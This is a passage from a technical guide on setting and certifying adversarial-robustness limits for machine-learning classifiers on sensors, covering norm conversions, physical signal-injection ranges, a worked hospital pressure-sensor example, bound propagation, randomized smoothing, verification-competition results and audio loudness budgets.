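Ordinary noise and drift involve no attacker, and a norm ball large enough to contain them also contains much more harmful changes. Suppose an input has 3,072 values, each with independent random noise of standard deviation σ. The L2 size of the noise will almost always be close to σ × √3,072, or about 55σ. An attacker limited to an L2 size of 55σ could move the input that full distance in the direction that hurts the model most, whereas the noise typically moves it only about σ in that direction.

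In tests on radio signals by Flowers and colleagues, an FGSM perturbation reduced the classifier to random guessing with about a sixth of the power that random noise needed. A model that tolerates noise may therefore still fail against an attacker with the same power. A buyer concerned only with noise can test with recorded noise, which is much less demanding than certifying the model against every perturbation in a ball that contains it. A slow drift that shifts all readings equally covers even less of the ball, because it moves the input along a single line.

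**Tampering with digital data** lets the attacker change any or all of the values by any amount, so a norm ball doesn't describe this attacker unless something checks the data. Suppose a monitor compares every value with a trusted second sensor and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than T. To avoid the alarm, the attacker must stay within an L∞ distance T of the second sensor's readings. A norm ball then describes the attacker exactly, with a radius set by the product's design, provided it is centred on the trusted readings. A ball centred on the first sensor's true readings would also have to allow for the normal disagreement between the two sensors.

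**Altered objects in the scene** usually produce large changes in a few places, which the common L∞ and L2 limits exclude. A sticker that turns black pixels white across 5% of a CIFAR-10 image changes 153 values by their full range. Its L∞ size is 1.0, about 32 times the common limit of 8/255, and its L2 size is 12.4, about 25 times the common limit of 0.5. An L∞ limit large enough to allow the sticker would allow every possible image. An L0 limit of 153 values allows the sticker, but also lets the attacker scatter those changes across the image. Specifying the object's size, position and surface describes this attacker better than any norm.

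**Signal injection** works because, according to *Sensor Security*, a transducer cannot distinguish a false signal from a real one. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) models the simplest kind as a sensor output voltage proportional to s(t) + a(t), the true signal plus the injected one. Sound at an accelerometer's resonant frequency, at which its moving parts vibrate most strongly, adds a wave of the form A·cos(ωt + φ). The attacker chooses only the strength A, the frequency ω and the timing φ. An L∞ ball of radius A contains every such wave, but it also allows each reading to change independently, so the attacker cannot produce most of the perturbations in it.

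A stronger injection can push the input outside the perturbation ball. For example, bright laser light can hold an optical sensor at its maximum output, which is a larger change than any small budget allows.

Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers find it hard to produce an arbitrary change in the data by sending signals at a sensor, which gives AI systems some natural resistance. Some researchers have overcome this by optimising the physical signal itself, searching for the settings that fool the model. A tester can run the same search over A, ω and φ. A proof of robustness over the whole L∞ ball would also cover these attacks, but the supplier might have to give up accuracy to resist changes that nobody can make.

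### Deriving a limit

A hypothetical classifier monitors the difference in air pressure between a hospital isolation room and the corridor. It takes 1,000 readings a second and labels each one-second window "sealed" or "leaking". The attacker stands in the corridor with a loudspeaker and wants a leak to go unreported. The figures below are invented, but an engineer could measure each quantity.

The limit should apply at the point in the signal chain where the attacker acts. Flowers and colleagues distinguish three kinds of radio attacker: those who write directly to the classifier's input, those who add a perturbation at the transmitter, and those who send it from a separate device. A limit for the first kind applies to numbers in a computer, while the other two send signals that must travel through the air and the receiver's electronics. The hospital attacker acts on the air at the sensor's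 opening, and a limit stated there stays valid when a software update changes the model's input.

Pascals are a suitable unit for the limit in this case because both the loudspeaker's output and the sensor's readings can be expressed in pascals. Other sensors need other units, such as kelvin for a thermal camera or metres for lidar. The limit also needs to specify the form of the signal, which here is a steady tone between 20 and 200 Hz with a stated peak pressure.

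The engineer measures the noise floor by holding the pressure constant and recording several thousand readings, which have a standard deviation of 0.1 Pa. To measure the calibration error, the engineer compares the sensor with a reference instrument at several pressures and finds errors of up to 0.5 Pa.

A noise allowance of three standard deviations is too small for a window of 1,000 readings. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, 0.27% of readings fall outside the allowance, so about 93% of windows contain at least one such reading. With an allowance of five standard deviations, or 0.5 Pa, roughly one window in 1,700 contains such a reading. Noise and calibration error together can then reach 1.0 Pa with no attacker present, so a smaller limit on the total change would not cover normal operation.

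**Estimate the attacker's reach.** Power, distance and access decide this. Xiao and colleagues collected published attacks and rated what each one required:

| Attack | Longest range | Main practical obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound into a microphone | About 20 m | Longer range needs less portable equipment |
| Sound or ultrasound at a non-acoustic sensor's resonance | 7.7 m | Attacker must know the resonant frequency, and often needs an amplifier |
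| Laser that saturates an optical sensor | More than 10 m | Keeping the beam on the target |
| Modulated laser into a microphone | 25 m | Keeping the beam on the target, often with a tripod |
| Radio waves into a sensor's wiring | Often 0.1 m or less | Expensive, bulky equipment and precise positioning |
| Electrical interference through a cable | More than 10 m | Attacker must know which frequencies get through |

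These distances come from demonstrations, so they are not upper bounds. Xiao and colleagues warn that attack researchers tend to pick conditions that favour the attack, which could make the table too pessimistic. They also expect better-focused sound and radio beams to extend the ranges. An engineer who bases a limit on these figures should record their date and review them.

Suppose the loudspeaker in the hospital produces a peak of 20 Pa at 1 m, and a locked door keeps the attacker at least 4 m away. In open air, sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance, so at most 5 Pa reaches the narrow tube in front of the sensor. A test shows that the tube passes at most a fifth of the pressure of any tone in the range, which leaves at most 1 Pa at the sensor. If the attacker could get as close as 1 m, the limit would be 4 Pa. Corridor walls reflect sound, so the engineer should check the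 estimate on site.

The tube's response has to be measured in a test because a datasheet is unlikely to include it. Xiao and colleagues found that manufacturers mostly test sensors with the signals the sensors are meant to measure. Electromagnetic compatibility tests include unwanted radio signals, but only in certain frequency ranges.

An attack weaker than the noise floor can still matter, so an engineer cannot dismiss it without testing. Flowers and colleagues found that an FGSM perturbation with a thousandth of the signal's power did more damage than random noise of equal power. In one of their examples, adding noise with half the perturbation's power restored the correct label on average, but other examples did not recover.

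The physical limit has to be carried forward through the software's preprocessing to the model's input. The hospital software subtracts the average of each window and divides by its standard deviation, so that quiet and busy periods give the model similar inputs. Subtracting the average removes any constant calibration error. Dividing by the standard deviation is a kind of automatic gain control, so the same 1 Pa tone has a different size in each window. In a quiet window with a standard deviation of 0.5 Pa, the tone's peak appears to become 1/0.5 = 2.0 at the model's input. With a standard deviation of 4 Pa, it appears to become 0.25.

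Both figures are too low, because the tone also changes the standard deviation. In the quiet window, the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to √(0.5² + 1²/2) = 0.87 Pa. Without the tone, a reading 1.5 Pa above the average reaches the model as 1.5/0.5 = 3.0. If the tone lowers that reading by 1 Pa, the model receives 0.5/0.87 = 0.58. The change is 2.4, which exceeds a budget of 2.0.

The simplest remedy is to add the tone to recorded pressure readings before preprocessing and run the whole chain on the result. This also accounts for effects that weaken an attack, such as filters that remove high frequencies and converters that round away small changes. The requirement might read: "The model shall give the correct label when a tone of up to 1 Pa peak, at any frequency from 20 to 200 Hz and with any timing, is present at the sensor opening, in addition to normal noise and a calibration error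 of up to 0.5 Pa."

### Converting between norms

A proof tool may support a different norm from the one in the requirement. The tone above has an L∞ size of 1 Pa and, over 1,000 readings, an L2 size of √(1,000/2) = 22.4 Pa. For an arbitrary change δ to an input with d values, the L2 and L∞ sizes obey

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

The two sizes on the left are equal when only one value changes. The two on the right are equal when every value changes by the same amount, up or down. The general rule for norms p < q is

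‖δ‖q ≤ ‖δ‖p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) · ‖δ‖q

where 1/q counts as zero for L∞.

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, so √d is 55.4. Changing every value by 8/255, or 0.0314, therefore gives a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.0314 × 55.4 = 1.74 and an L1 size of 0.0314 × 3,072 = 96.4.

Converting a guarantee from one norm to another weakens it. By the r/√d rule, an L2 guarantee of 0.5 on such an image covers L∞ changes only up to 0.009, or 2.3 steps of 255. In the other direction, an L∞ guarantee of 8/255 covers L2 changes only up to 0.0314, because an L2 attacker can put the whole change into one value. Converting that guarantee to L2 and back to L∞ would shrink it by a factor of 55, although the model would be just as robust.

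Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, found a way to lose less of a guarantee when converting between norms. Suppose a model has an L1 guarantee of 3 and an L∞ guarantee of 0.03 on a 3,072-value input. The inequalities above give an L2 guarantee of max(0.03, 3/55.4) = 0.054. Combining the two guarantees raises it only to 0.061.

But many networks consist of regions in which the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Inside one region, the boundary between two classes is flat. If that boundary misses both balls, it also misses every straight line segment between them, so the guarantee covers the space between the balls. When the L1 radius is a whole multiple of the L∞ radius, the L2 guarantee is the square root of their product, here √(3 × 0.03) = 0.3. That is more than five times the radius from the simple conversion,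 and it doesn't depend on d. The balls must fit inside one region, so Croce and Hein had to train networks to have large regions around the training inputs.

The choice of norm should depend on which changes leave the correct label intact. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) compares MNIST digits and finds a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart under L2 but 0.996 apart under L∞. An L∞ attacker with the usual MNIST limit of 0.3 can't turn one into the other, but can add noise with an L2 size of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. An L2 limit large enough to allow that noise would also allow the attacker to change the 7 into the 9. For radio, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (2020) calls L2 the natural choice because it reflects the power of the perturbation.

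### Input length and rescaling

Since the conversion factor contains d, the same number means different things for inputs of different lengths:

| Input | Number of values | Largest L2 size at L∞ 8/255 | L∞ change covered by an L2 guarantee of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short radio recording | 256 | 0.50 | 8.0/255 |
| MNIST image | 784 | 0.88 | 4.6/255 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 1.74 | 2.3/255 |
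| 224 by 224 colour image | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.33/255 |

For the 256-value recording, an L2 guarantee of 0.5 covers a change of almost exactly 8/255 to every value. A requirement for recordings of varying length can avoid part of this problem by limiting the root-mean-square change, which is the L2 size divided by √d, where d is the number of values. Doubling the length of a steady hum leaves its root-mean-square size unchanged but raises its L2 size by 41%.

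That makes the limits comparable, but the tests can still differ in difficulty. Flowers and colleagues trained three copies of a radio classifier on recordings of 128, 256 and 512 samples, then tested them with perturbations of the same strength per sample. When the perturbation was extremely weak, the network with the longest recordings was the most accurate. Above about a thirtieth of the signal's power, the order was completely reversed, and the network with the shortest recordings was the most accurate. A supplier who lengthens the recordings to improve ordinary accuracy should therefore repeat the robustness test.

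*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, before training, many standard networks have a vulnerability to small changes that grows with the square root of the input dimension. The proof does not extend to trained networks, but *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found across many image datasets and network types that adversarial examples become easier to construct as inputs grow. It does not establish whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. It also found that forcing one particular wrong label needs only a slightly larger change than forcing any wrong label, and that this gap narrows as inputs grow. A requirement for a high-resolution sensor should therefore not assume that a specific error, such as reading "leaking" as "sealed", is much harder to cause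 than an arbitrary one.

Rescaling changes a limit more predictably. If software multiplies every value by a constant, the limit must be multiplied by the same constant. A limit of 8/255 on a 0-to-1 scale becomes 16/255 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 0.125 if the software instead divides the 0-to-1 values by a standard deviation of 0.25.

Averaging needs more care because it affects noise and attacks differently. Suppose the hospital software replaced each group of four pressure readings with their average. Independent noise would fall by half, from 0.1 to 0.05 Pa, but an attacker who shifted all four readings by 1 Pa would still shift the average by 1 Pa, so an L∞ limit would stay the same. An L2 limit would halve because the model would receive 250 values instead of 1,000.

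## Proving or testing that a model meets the limit

A supplier who has worked out the limit at the model's input can collect three kinds of evidence that the model meets it. Attack search looks for an input within the limit that the model gets wrong. Bound propagation calculates the range of outputs the model could give for any input within the limit. Randomized smoothing takes a vote among the model's predictions on noisy copies of the input and derives a radius from the result.

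A network small enough to work by hand shows how the first two differ. It takes two values, x₁ and x₂, and has two ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

lead = h₁ + h₂ − 0.75

The lead is the correct class's score minus the only other class's score, so the model labels the input correctly as long as the lead is positive. For the input (0.5, 0.4), h₁ is 0.9, h₂ is 0.1 and the lead is 0.25.

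### Searching for a failure

Suppose the attacker may change each value by up to 0.13. Near the starting input, both units pass on their inputs, so the lead equals 2x₁ − 0.75 and x₂ has no effect. A single FGSM step therefore changes only x₁, from 0.5 to 0.37. But x₁ − x₂ is now −0.03, so h₂ is zero and the attack fails because the lead is still positive, at 0.37 + 0.40 − 0.75 = 0.02.

At the new point the lead also depends on x₂, so PGD's next step lowers x₂ to 0.27. This changes h₁ to 0.64 and h₂ to 0.10, and the lead falls to −0.01. A tester who had stopped after the first step would have reported that the network withstood a change of 0.13.

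Anyone can confirm a failure by running the model once on the input that caused it. The organisers of an annual contest for verifiers rely on this to settle disagreements. In 2026, they ran every claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment and required its input to meet the stated limits exactly (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

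A search can miss a failure, and one set of problems in the 2026 competition contains counterexamples that its designers hid from PGD. Simple searches still find most failures. SuperSimple, a minimal entry that runs PGD and then a basic form of bound propagation, found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for the winning tool. It completed only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982.

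Attack search works on a model of any size, and the tester can run it through the whole signal chain. For the hospital pressure classifier, which must withstand a 1 Pa tone, the tester could try every whole-number frequency from 20 to 200 Hz at full strength, with 36 different timings. That takes 6,516 runs for each one-second window. The tester should also try weaker tones, because the software rescales each window, so the strongest tone may not do the most damage.

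### Calculating bounds layer by layer

Interval bound propagation replaces each value with a range. If a layer computes Wx + b and its inputs lie between l and u, Li and colleagues give the lowest and highest outputs as

lowest = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

highest = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A ReLU then raises any negative end of a range to zero. With a budget of 0.1, the small network gives:

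| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| h₁ | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.3 |
| lead | −0.05 | 0.65 |

The lowest computed lead is −0.05, so the verifier returns "not verified". No input within the budget has that lead. Interval propagation gets it by combining h₁ = 0.7 with h₂ = 0, as if the two units were independent. Both depend on x₂, which must be 0.3 for h₁ to be as low as 0.7, and h₂ is then 0.1.

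Linear bound propagation avoids this by carrying formulas forward instead of numbers. The sum x₁ + x₂ is always positive here, so h₁ equals it. A ReLU's output is never smaller than its input, so h₂ is at least x₁ − x₂. Therefore

lead ≥ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 0.75 = 2x₁ − 0.75 ≥ 0.05

and the proof succeeds. It depends on choosing the right lower bound for h₂. It is equally true that h₂ is at least zero, but that would give x₁ + x₂ − 0.75, which can be as low as −0.05. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, adjusts such choices automatically to raise the final bound.

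When no single formula is good enough, a verifier can split the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. If x₁ is at least x₂, the lead is 2x₁ − 0.75, which is at least 0.05. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, h₂ is zero and the lead is x₁ + x₂ − 0.75, which is larger than 2x₁ − 0.75, so it is also above 0.05. Splitting on every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative gives an exact answer, but 20 such units can produce more than a million cases. Verifiers calculate bounds for each case before splitting it further, and these bounds often make further splitting unnecessary.

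This input's label can first change at a budget of 0.125, but interval propagation proves robustness only below 0.075. Li and colleagues report similar or larger gaps on real networks. Even the tightest method that replaces each ReLU separately with linear bounds usually certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the exact one. Interval propagation takes only about as much computation as running the model a few times.

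### What verifiers can handle

The time needed for an exact answer can grow exponentially with the number of ReLU units, so a verifier has to be tested to find out which networks it can handle in practice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranked seven tools, and the 2026 competition ranked 13. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94%. It ran on a machine with a 24 GB graphics processor, with time limits of about 20 seconds to 20 minutes per problem.

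A supplier can't expect the same success rate on an ordinary model. Nearly a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers that take only 30 input values. The largest network, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, accounts for 18 problems, and in some of those the attacker can change only one pixel. Another set uses a budget of 1/255 on two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with at most 76,000 parameters each.

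A better guide to image models comes from six networks that Kaulen trained specifically to make proofs easier. He gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. The results, in Ladner and colleagues, were:

| Images and L∞ budget | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
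| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network, but it may be more robust. If every undecided image turned out to be robust, the wide network's score would rise to 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. The undecided images across all six networks took about 35 days of computing time.

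At 8/255, these networks mislabel more than four in ten unaltered images. The leading RobustBench entry of March 2021 mislabelled fewer than one in ten, and it withstood AutoAttack on 66.6% of images. Part of the gap in robustness may be due to weaknesses that AutoAttack missed, but the gap on unaltered images shows how much accuracy a supplier may have to give up for a proof at this limit. Progress has also been slow. Li and colleagues' August 2022 leaderboard already included a certified accuracy of 40.1% at 8/255, from a network with specially designed layers.

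Sensor models may be easier to verify than image models because many have fewer inputs. The competition's problems include an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs and a bearing-life estimator with 400 to 800. A pressure classifier that takes 1,000 readings is not far above that range.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT gave 94 such answers and α,β-CROWN gave one. There may have been more, because the organisers can usually catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A buyer can reduce the risk of relying on a false proof by asking for proofs from two independently written tools. Writing a second tool may no longer take long. Two people spent two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code to write Vibecheck, which came second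 with no recorded errors.

Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verifiers analyze a network as if its arithmetic were exact, whereas a product's processor rounds every result. According to Li and colleagues, researchers have exploited this difference to make some verifiers return wrong results. A supplier who compresses a network to 8-bit whole numbers for use in a sensor should verify the compressed network, since a proof about the original does not cover it.

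### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing requires no knowledge of the network's structure. It turns an existing model into a new classifier, whose answer is the class that wins most often when random noise is added to the input. The steps are:

1. Choose the standard deviation σ of the noise, and train the model on noisy inputs so that it copes with them.
2. Classify a small batch of noisy copies to find the leading class.
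3. Classify n fresh noisy copies and count how many receive that class.
4. Calculate a lower bound p on the leading class's true share of the vote. The chance that the bound is too high must be at most α.
5. If p is above one half, the winner stays the same for every input within an L2 distance R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no certificate.

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 because 84% of values lie below one standard deviation above the mean. Cullen and colleagues give a more general formula, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Setting q to 1 − p gives the formula in step 5.

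The method works because a small shift in the input leaves most of the noisy copies in the same region. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the leading class from the others, and an attacker moves the input straight towards it. A shift of length r then reduces the leading class's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). The share stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

Suppose σ is 0.25, n is 10,000 and α is 0.001, and the leading class receives 9,000 votes. The lower bound on its share is about 0.890 and Φ⁻¹(0.890) is 1.23, so R = 0.25 × 1.23 = 0.31. Using the observed share of 0.9 instead of the lower bound would give 0.32.

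Smoothing has an advantage for sensors because the supplier can add the noise before preprocessing, so the radius is in physical units. The hospital software divides each window of pressure readings by its standard deviation. A bound-propagation tool would have to track ranges of values through that division, whereas smoothing treats the division as part of the model.

Smoothing takes n runs of the model for each certificate. Cullen and colleagues note that these runs can happen in parallel and need only enough memory for one copy of the model, whereas bound propagation usually needs a single pass but far more memory. Smoothing works with almost any architecture, and in 2022 Li and colleagues found that only smoothing could certify useful radii on full-size ImageNet pictures. It works best for L2 limits, because converting the radius to L∞ divides it by the square root of the number of input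 values. VNN-COMP does not cover smoothing, so buyers have no common test for comparing its computing demands with those of bound propagation.

The certificate for a smoothed classifier applies only to the majority vote over the model's outputs on many noisy copies of a reading, so a supplier who relies on it must build that vote into the product. The certificate does not cover a device that runs the original model once per reading.

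### The ceiling set by the number of copies

The number of noisy copies limits the radius, however robust the model is. If the leading class's true share is p, the chance that all n copies vote for it is pⁿ. When all the copies do agree, the tester can rule out only those values of p for which this chance is below α. The lower bound is therefore the value at which pⁿ = α, which gives

p = α^(1/n)

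R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

With 10,000 copies and an α of 0.001, p is 0.99931 and the largest possible radius is 3.20σ. If the model classifies one copy differently from the rest, the radius falls to 3.11σ.

| Copies (α = 0.001) | Lower bound on p if all agree | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
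| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

At the bottom of the table, using ten times as many copies raises the largest certifiable radius by only about half a σ. With 10,000 copies, the test cannot certify a radius above 3.20σ, so a graph of certified accuracy against radius will fall to zero there even if the model could withstand larger perturbations. A test report should state σ, n and α so that readers can recognise this limit.

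A supplier can raise the ceiling by adding more noise, if the model still works with it. Over 1,000 readings, the 1 Pa tone in the hospital has an L2 size of 22.4 Pa. Certifying that radius with 10,000 copies takes a σ of at least 7.0 Pa, and at 7.0 Pa the model must give every copy the same label. With a σ of 10 Pa, a lower bound of 98.7% is enough, but that is 100 times the sensor's own noise of 0.1 Pa. A classifier that uses the average pressure could still work, because averaging 1,000 readings reduces the added noise to about 0.3 Pa, but one that relies on brief changes in pressure probably could not.

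Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, avoid the ceiling by replacing random noise with a finite set of cases that a computer can run in full. Their method, which builds on one they published in 2021, divides the 0-to-1 scale of each input value into bins of width Λ and gives the classifier only the two ends of the bin that contains the value. It repeats this for every possible position of the bin edges and averages the class scores.

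If two inputs differ by δ in one value, an edge separates them in at most a fraction δ/Λ of cases. Each average score therefore changes by at most the L1 distance between the inputs divided by Λ. If the leading class is 0.6 ahead of the runner-up, it stays ahead for any L1 change below 0.3Λ.

The 2022 version varies the width of the bins, which produces certificates for distances that count one large change as smaller than many little changes with the same total. Such a distance suits an attacker who alters a few readings heavily. The exact method requires inputs with a fixed range and a limited number of levels, as the output of an analogue-to-digital converter has. But the number of cases grows with the number of levels. If the bins are as wide as the whole scale, the 2021 method needs 255 runs for 8-bit data and 4,095 for 12-bit data.

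### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argued at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Some of their objections concern the mathematics, and better reporting could resolve others.

They are right that a certificate does not show that a prediction is correct, and a better verifier would not change this. During testing, though, the supplier knows the true labels and can report certified accuracy. Mangal and colleagues prove that the model's accuracy under any attack within ε can't fall below its certified accuracy on inputs drawn from the same source. The proof assumes that no change within ε alters an input's true label and that inputs from different classes lie at least 2ε apart. Once the product is in use, nobody knows the true labels, so a certificate can't show whether a prediction is correct.

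A certificate also does not show that an input is free from attack. In the small network above, the genuine input (0.5, 0.4) has an exact radius of 0.125. An attacker who ignores the budget and submits (0.2, 0.2) gets a lead of −0.35, so the network gives the wrong label. That wrong label has a radius of 0.175, larger than the genuine input's. Cullen and colleagues say attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii, but warn that no theory supports using this to detect attacks.

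Mangal and colleagues prove that an input that passes the verifier's check is not an adversarial example. The two papers are mathematically consistent, despite the apparent contradiction, because the theorem covers only attackers who stay within ε and rules out only a change of label. If the model misclassified the original input, it will also misclassify the altered one.

Their complaint that a radius means little without the spacing of the data is easier to resolve, because the supplier can measure the spacing. Two correctly labelled inputs from different classes that are a distance D apart can't both have a radius above D/2, since the point halfway between them would then need two labels. If the supplier reports the smallest such distance in the test set, readers can judge whether a radius is large. Mangal and colleagues need the same measurement to check their assumption about spacing.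 Readers can also compare the radius, in the sensor's physical units, with what an attacker can produce. If the attacker can produce at most 1 Pa at the sensor, a radius that covers 1 Pa is useful whatever the spacing of the data.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker, and they recommend showing certified radii only to trusted users. Some of them showed in 2024 that an attacker who knows the radius can skip the region where the label can't change and search beyond it. Hiding the radius would do little against an attacker who has a copy of the model and can run a verifier on it, but it could slow down one who can only send inputs to the product.

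Mangal and colleagues argue for certificates because defences that researchers had tested only against known attacks have repeatedly failed. A proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. They regard resistance to small norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They doubt that anyone can write a formula for "looks the same to a person", and if a second model judged similarity instead, an attacker could fool both models at once.

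They concede that if a product checks live inputs and refuses to answer when it finds no proof, an attacker can deliberately trigger refusals. In the hospital, an attacker who can't make a leak look sealed might still stop the monitor from answering, so staff would need to treat a refusal as a possible leak.

A live check has to be fast, so Mangal and colleagues favour networks with a known Lipschitz constant K, which limits how much the lead can change per unit of distance. Dividing the lead by K gives a certified radius after a single run of the model. In the small network, the lead changes by at most 2 per unit of L∞ distance, so a lead of 0.25 gives a radius of 0.125, which is exact. The radius is not always exact. Mangal and colleagues cite a proof that, for any data with well-separated classes, there is a function that makes it exact, but they acknowledge that training may not find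 that function. Cullen and colleagues add that these networks allow less choice of architecture and often have smaller certified radii than smoothing gives.

The 2026 competition results support parts of both positions. A verifier that may still have no result after 1,000 seconds is too slow for a sensor that makes a decision every second, which strengthens the argument for fast Lipschitz checks. The errors by several tools support the warning from Cullen and colleagues that certification software is not ready for products. The organisers have since published their evaluation platform, which partly meets Cullen and colleagues' request for shared tools. But the competition measures how well tools solve set problems, not whether certified products suffer fewer successful attacks, which is the main point in dispute.

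### Rotations, gain changes and other sets

A norm ball poorly describes a coordinated change to all readings. A gain change, for example, multiplies every reading by the same factor g. In the small network, the input (0.5, 0.4) becomes (0.5g, 0.4g) and the lead becomes g − 0.75, so the label is safe for every gain above 0.75. A gain of 2 moves x₁ by 0.5, four times the exact L∞ radius. An L∞ ball large enough to include that change would also include inputs the network misclassifies.

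A verifier can handle a gain change if the supplier adds a layer before the network to compute the altered readings from g. The verifier then has to cover the range of one number instead of 1,000. A tone of known frequency ω needs two numbers, because a·cos(ωt) + b·sin(ωt) can represent any strength and timing. If the frequency is unknown, the supplier would have to divide the range from 20 to 200 Hz into narrow bands and allow for the differences within each.

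Mangal and colleagues describe the same approach for rotations, with the limit on the angle instead of the pixels. The calculation is harder because the pixels of a rotated image rarely line up with the original grid, so software has to estimate the values in between.

The certified range for camera movement can be very small. One set of problems in the 2026 competition tests whether a classifier still recognises indoor objects when the camera moves by about 10 micrometres or turns by 0.00025 degrees. An ordinary robot's vibration could easily move its camera further. The researchers used a dense 3D model of the room to calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the tested movement. The verifier must then cover every combination of values within those ranges, including many that no camera movement could produce. The tested movements are probably so small because larger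 ones would widen the ranges until the proof failed.

A second network can generate the altered inputs when no formula describes the change. Another set of problems uses one to shear, or slant, images of handwritten digits, and the verifier checks the generator and the classifier together. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so the supplier needs separate measurements to show that these images match real shearing.

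Until 2026, the competition's file format could not express many of these conditions, so some teams had to build them into the network. The new version allows nonlinear formulas and several networks in one problem, but a tool must still support the operations involved.

Smoothing can also randomize the gain instead of the individual readings. The supplier classifies many copies of the input, each with a different random gain, and takes a vote. Successive gains multiply, so the supplier adds the noise to the logarithm of the gain. With a σ of 0.1 and a p of 0.890, the radius is 0.123, which covers gains from 0.88 to 1.13 regardless of the number of readings. This assumes that applying one gain after another has the same effect as applying a single combined gain. The assumption fails when a sensor saturates, because lowering the gain afterwards does not restore readings that have already reached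 the converter's maximum.

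## Audio: loudness, recording length and preprocessing

Digital audio is a series of samples, which are measurements of a microphone's signal taken thousands of times a second. Software commonly scales them so that the loudest sound the file can store reaches 1 or −1, a level known as full scale. Applying the image budget of 8/255 to this scale allows an attacker to change every sample by up to 0.031.

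Audio engineers would express that amount in decibels (dB). An amplitude ratio r is 20·log₁₀(r) dB, so a factor of 10 is 20 dB and a factor of 2 is about 6 dB. For the copied budget,

20·log₁₀(8/255) = −30 dB

so the perturbation is 30 dB below full scale. An engineer who took 8/255 as a fraction of the whole range from −1 to 1 would allow twice the change, which is only 24 dB below full scale.

How much harm this does depends on how loud the recording is. Its root-mean-square (RMS) level, the square root of the average squared sample, might be 0.1 for speech close to the microphone and 0.01 for speech from across a room. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares this level with the perturbation's:

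SNR = 20·log₁₀(RMS level of the signal / RMS level of the perturbation)

A higher SNR means a fainter perturbation. If the attacker moves every sample by the full budget, the results are:

| Change to every sample | Level below full scale | SNR, speech at 0.1 | SNR, speech at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 dB | 0 dB | −20 dB |
| 8/255 | 30 dB | 10 dB | −10 dB |
| 0.01 | 40 dB | 20 dB | 0 dB |
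| 0.001 | 60 dB | 40 dB | 20 dB |
| 0.0001 | 80 dB | 60 dB | 40 dB |
| 1/32,768, the smallest step in a 16-bit file | 90 dB | 70 dB | 50 dB |

At 8/255, the perturbation is louder than the quiet speech. The attacker could therefore play a different sentence over the speaker's, and transcribing the louder sentence would not be a model error.

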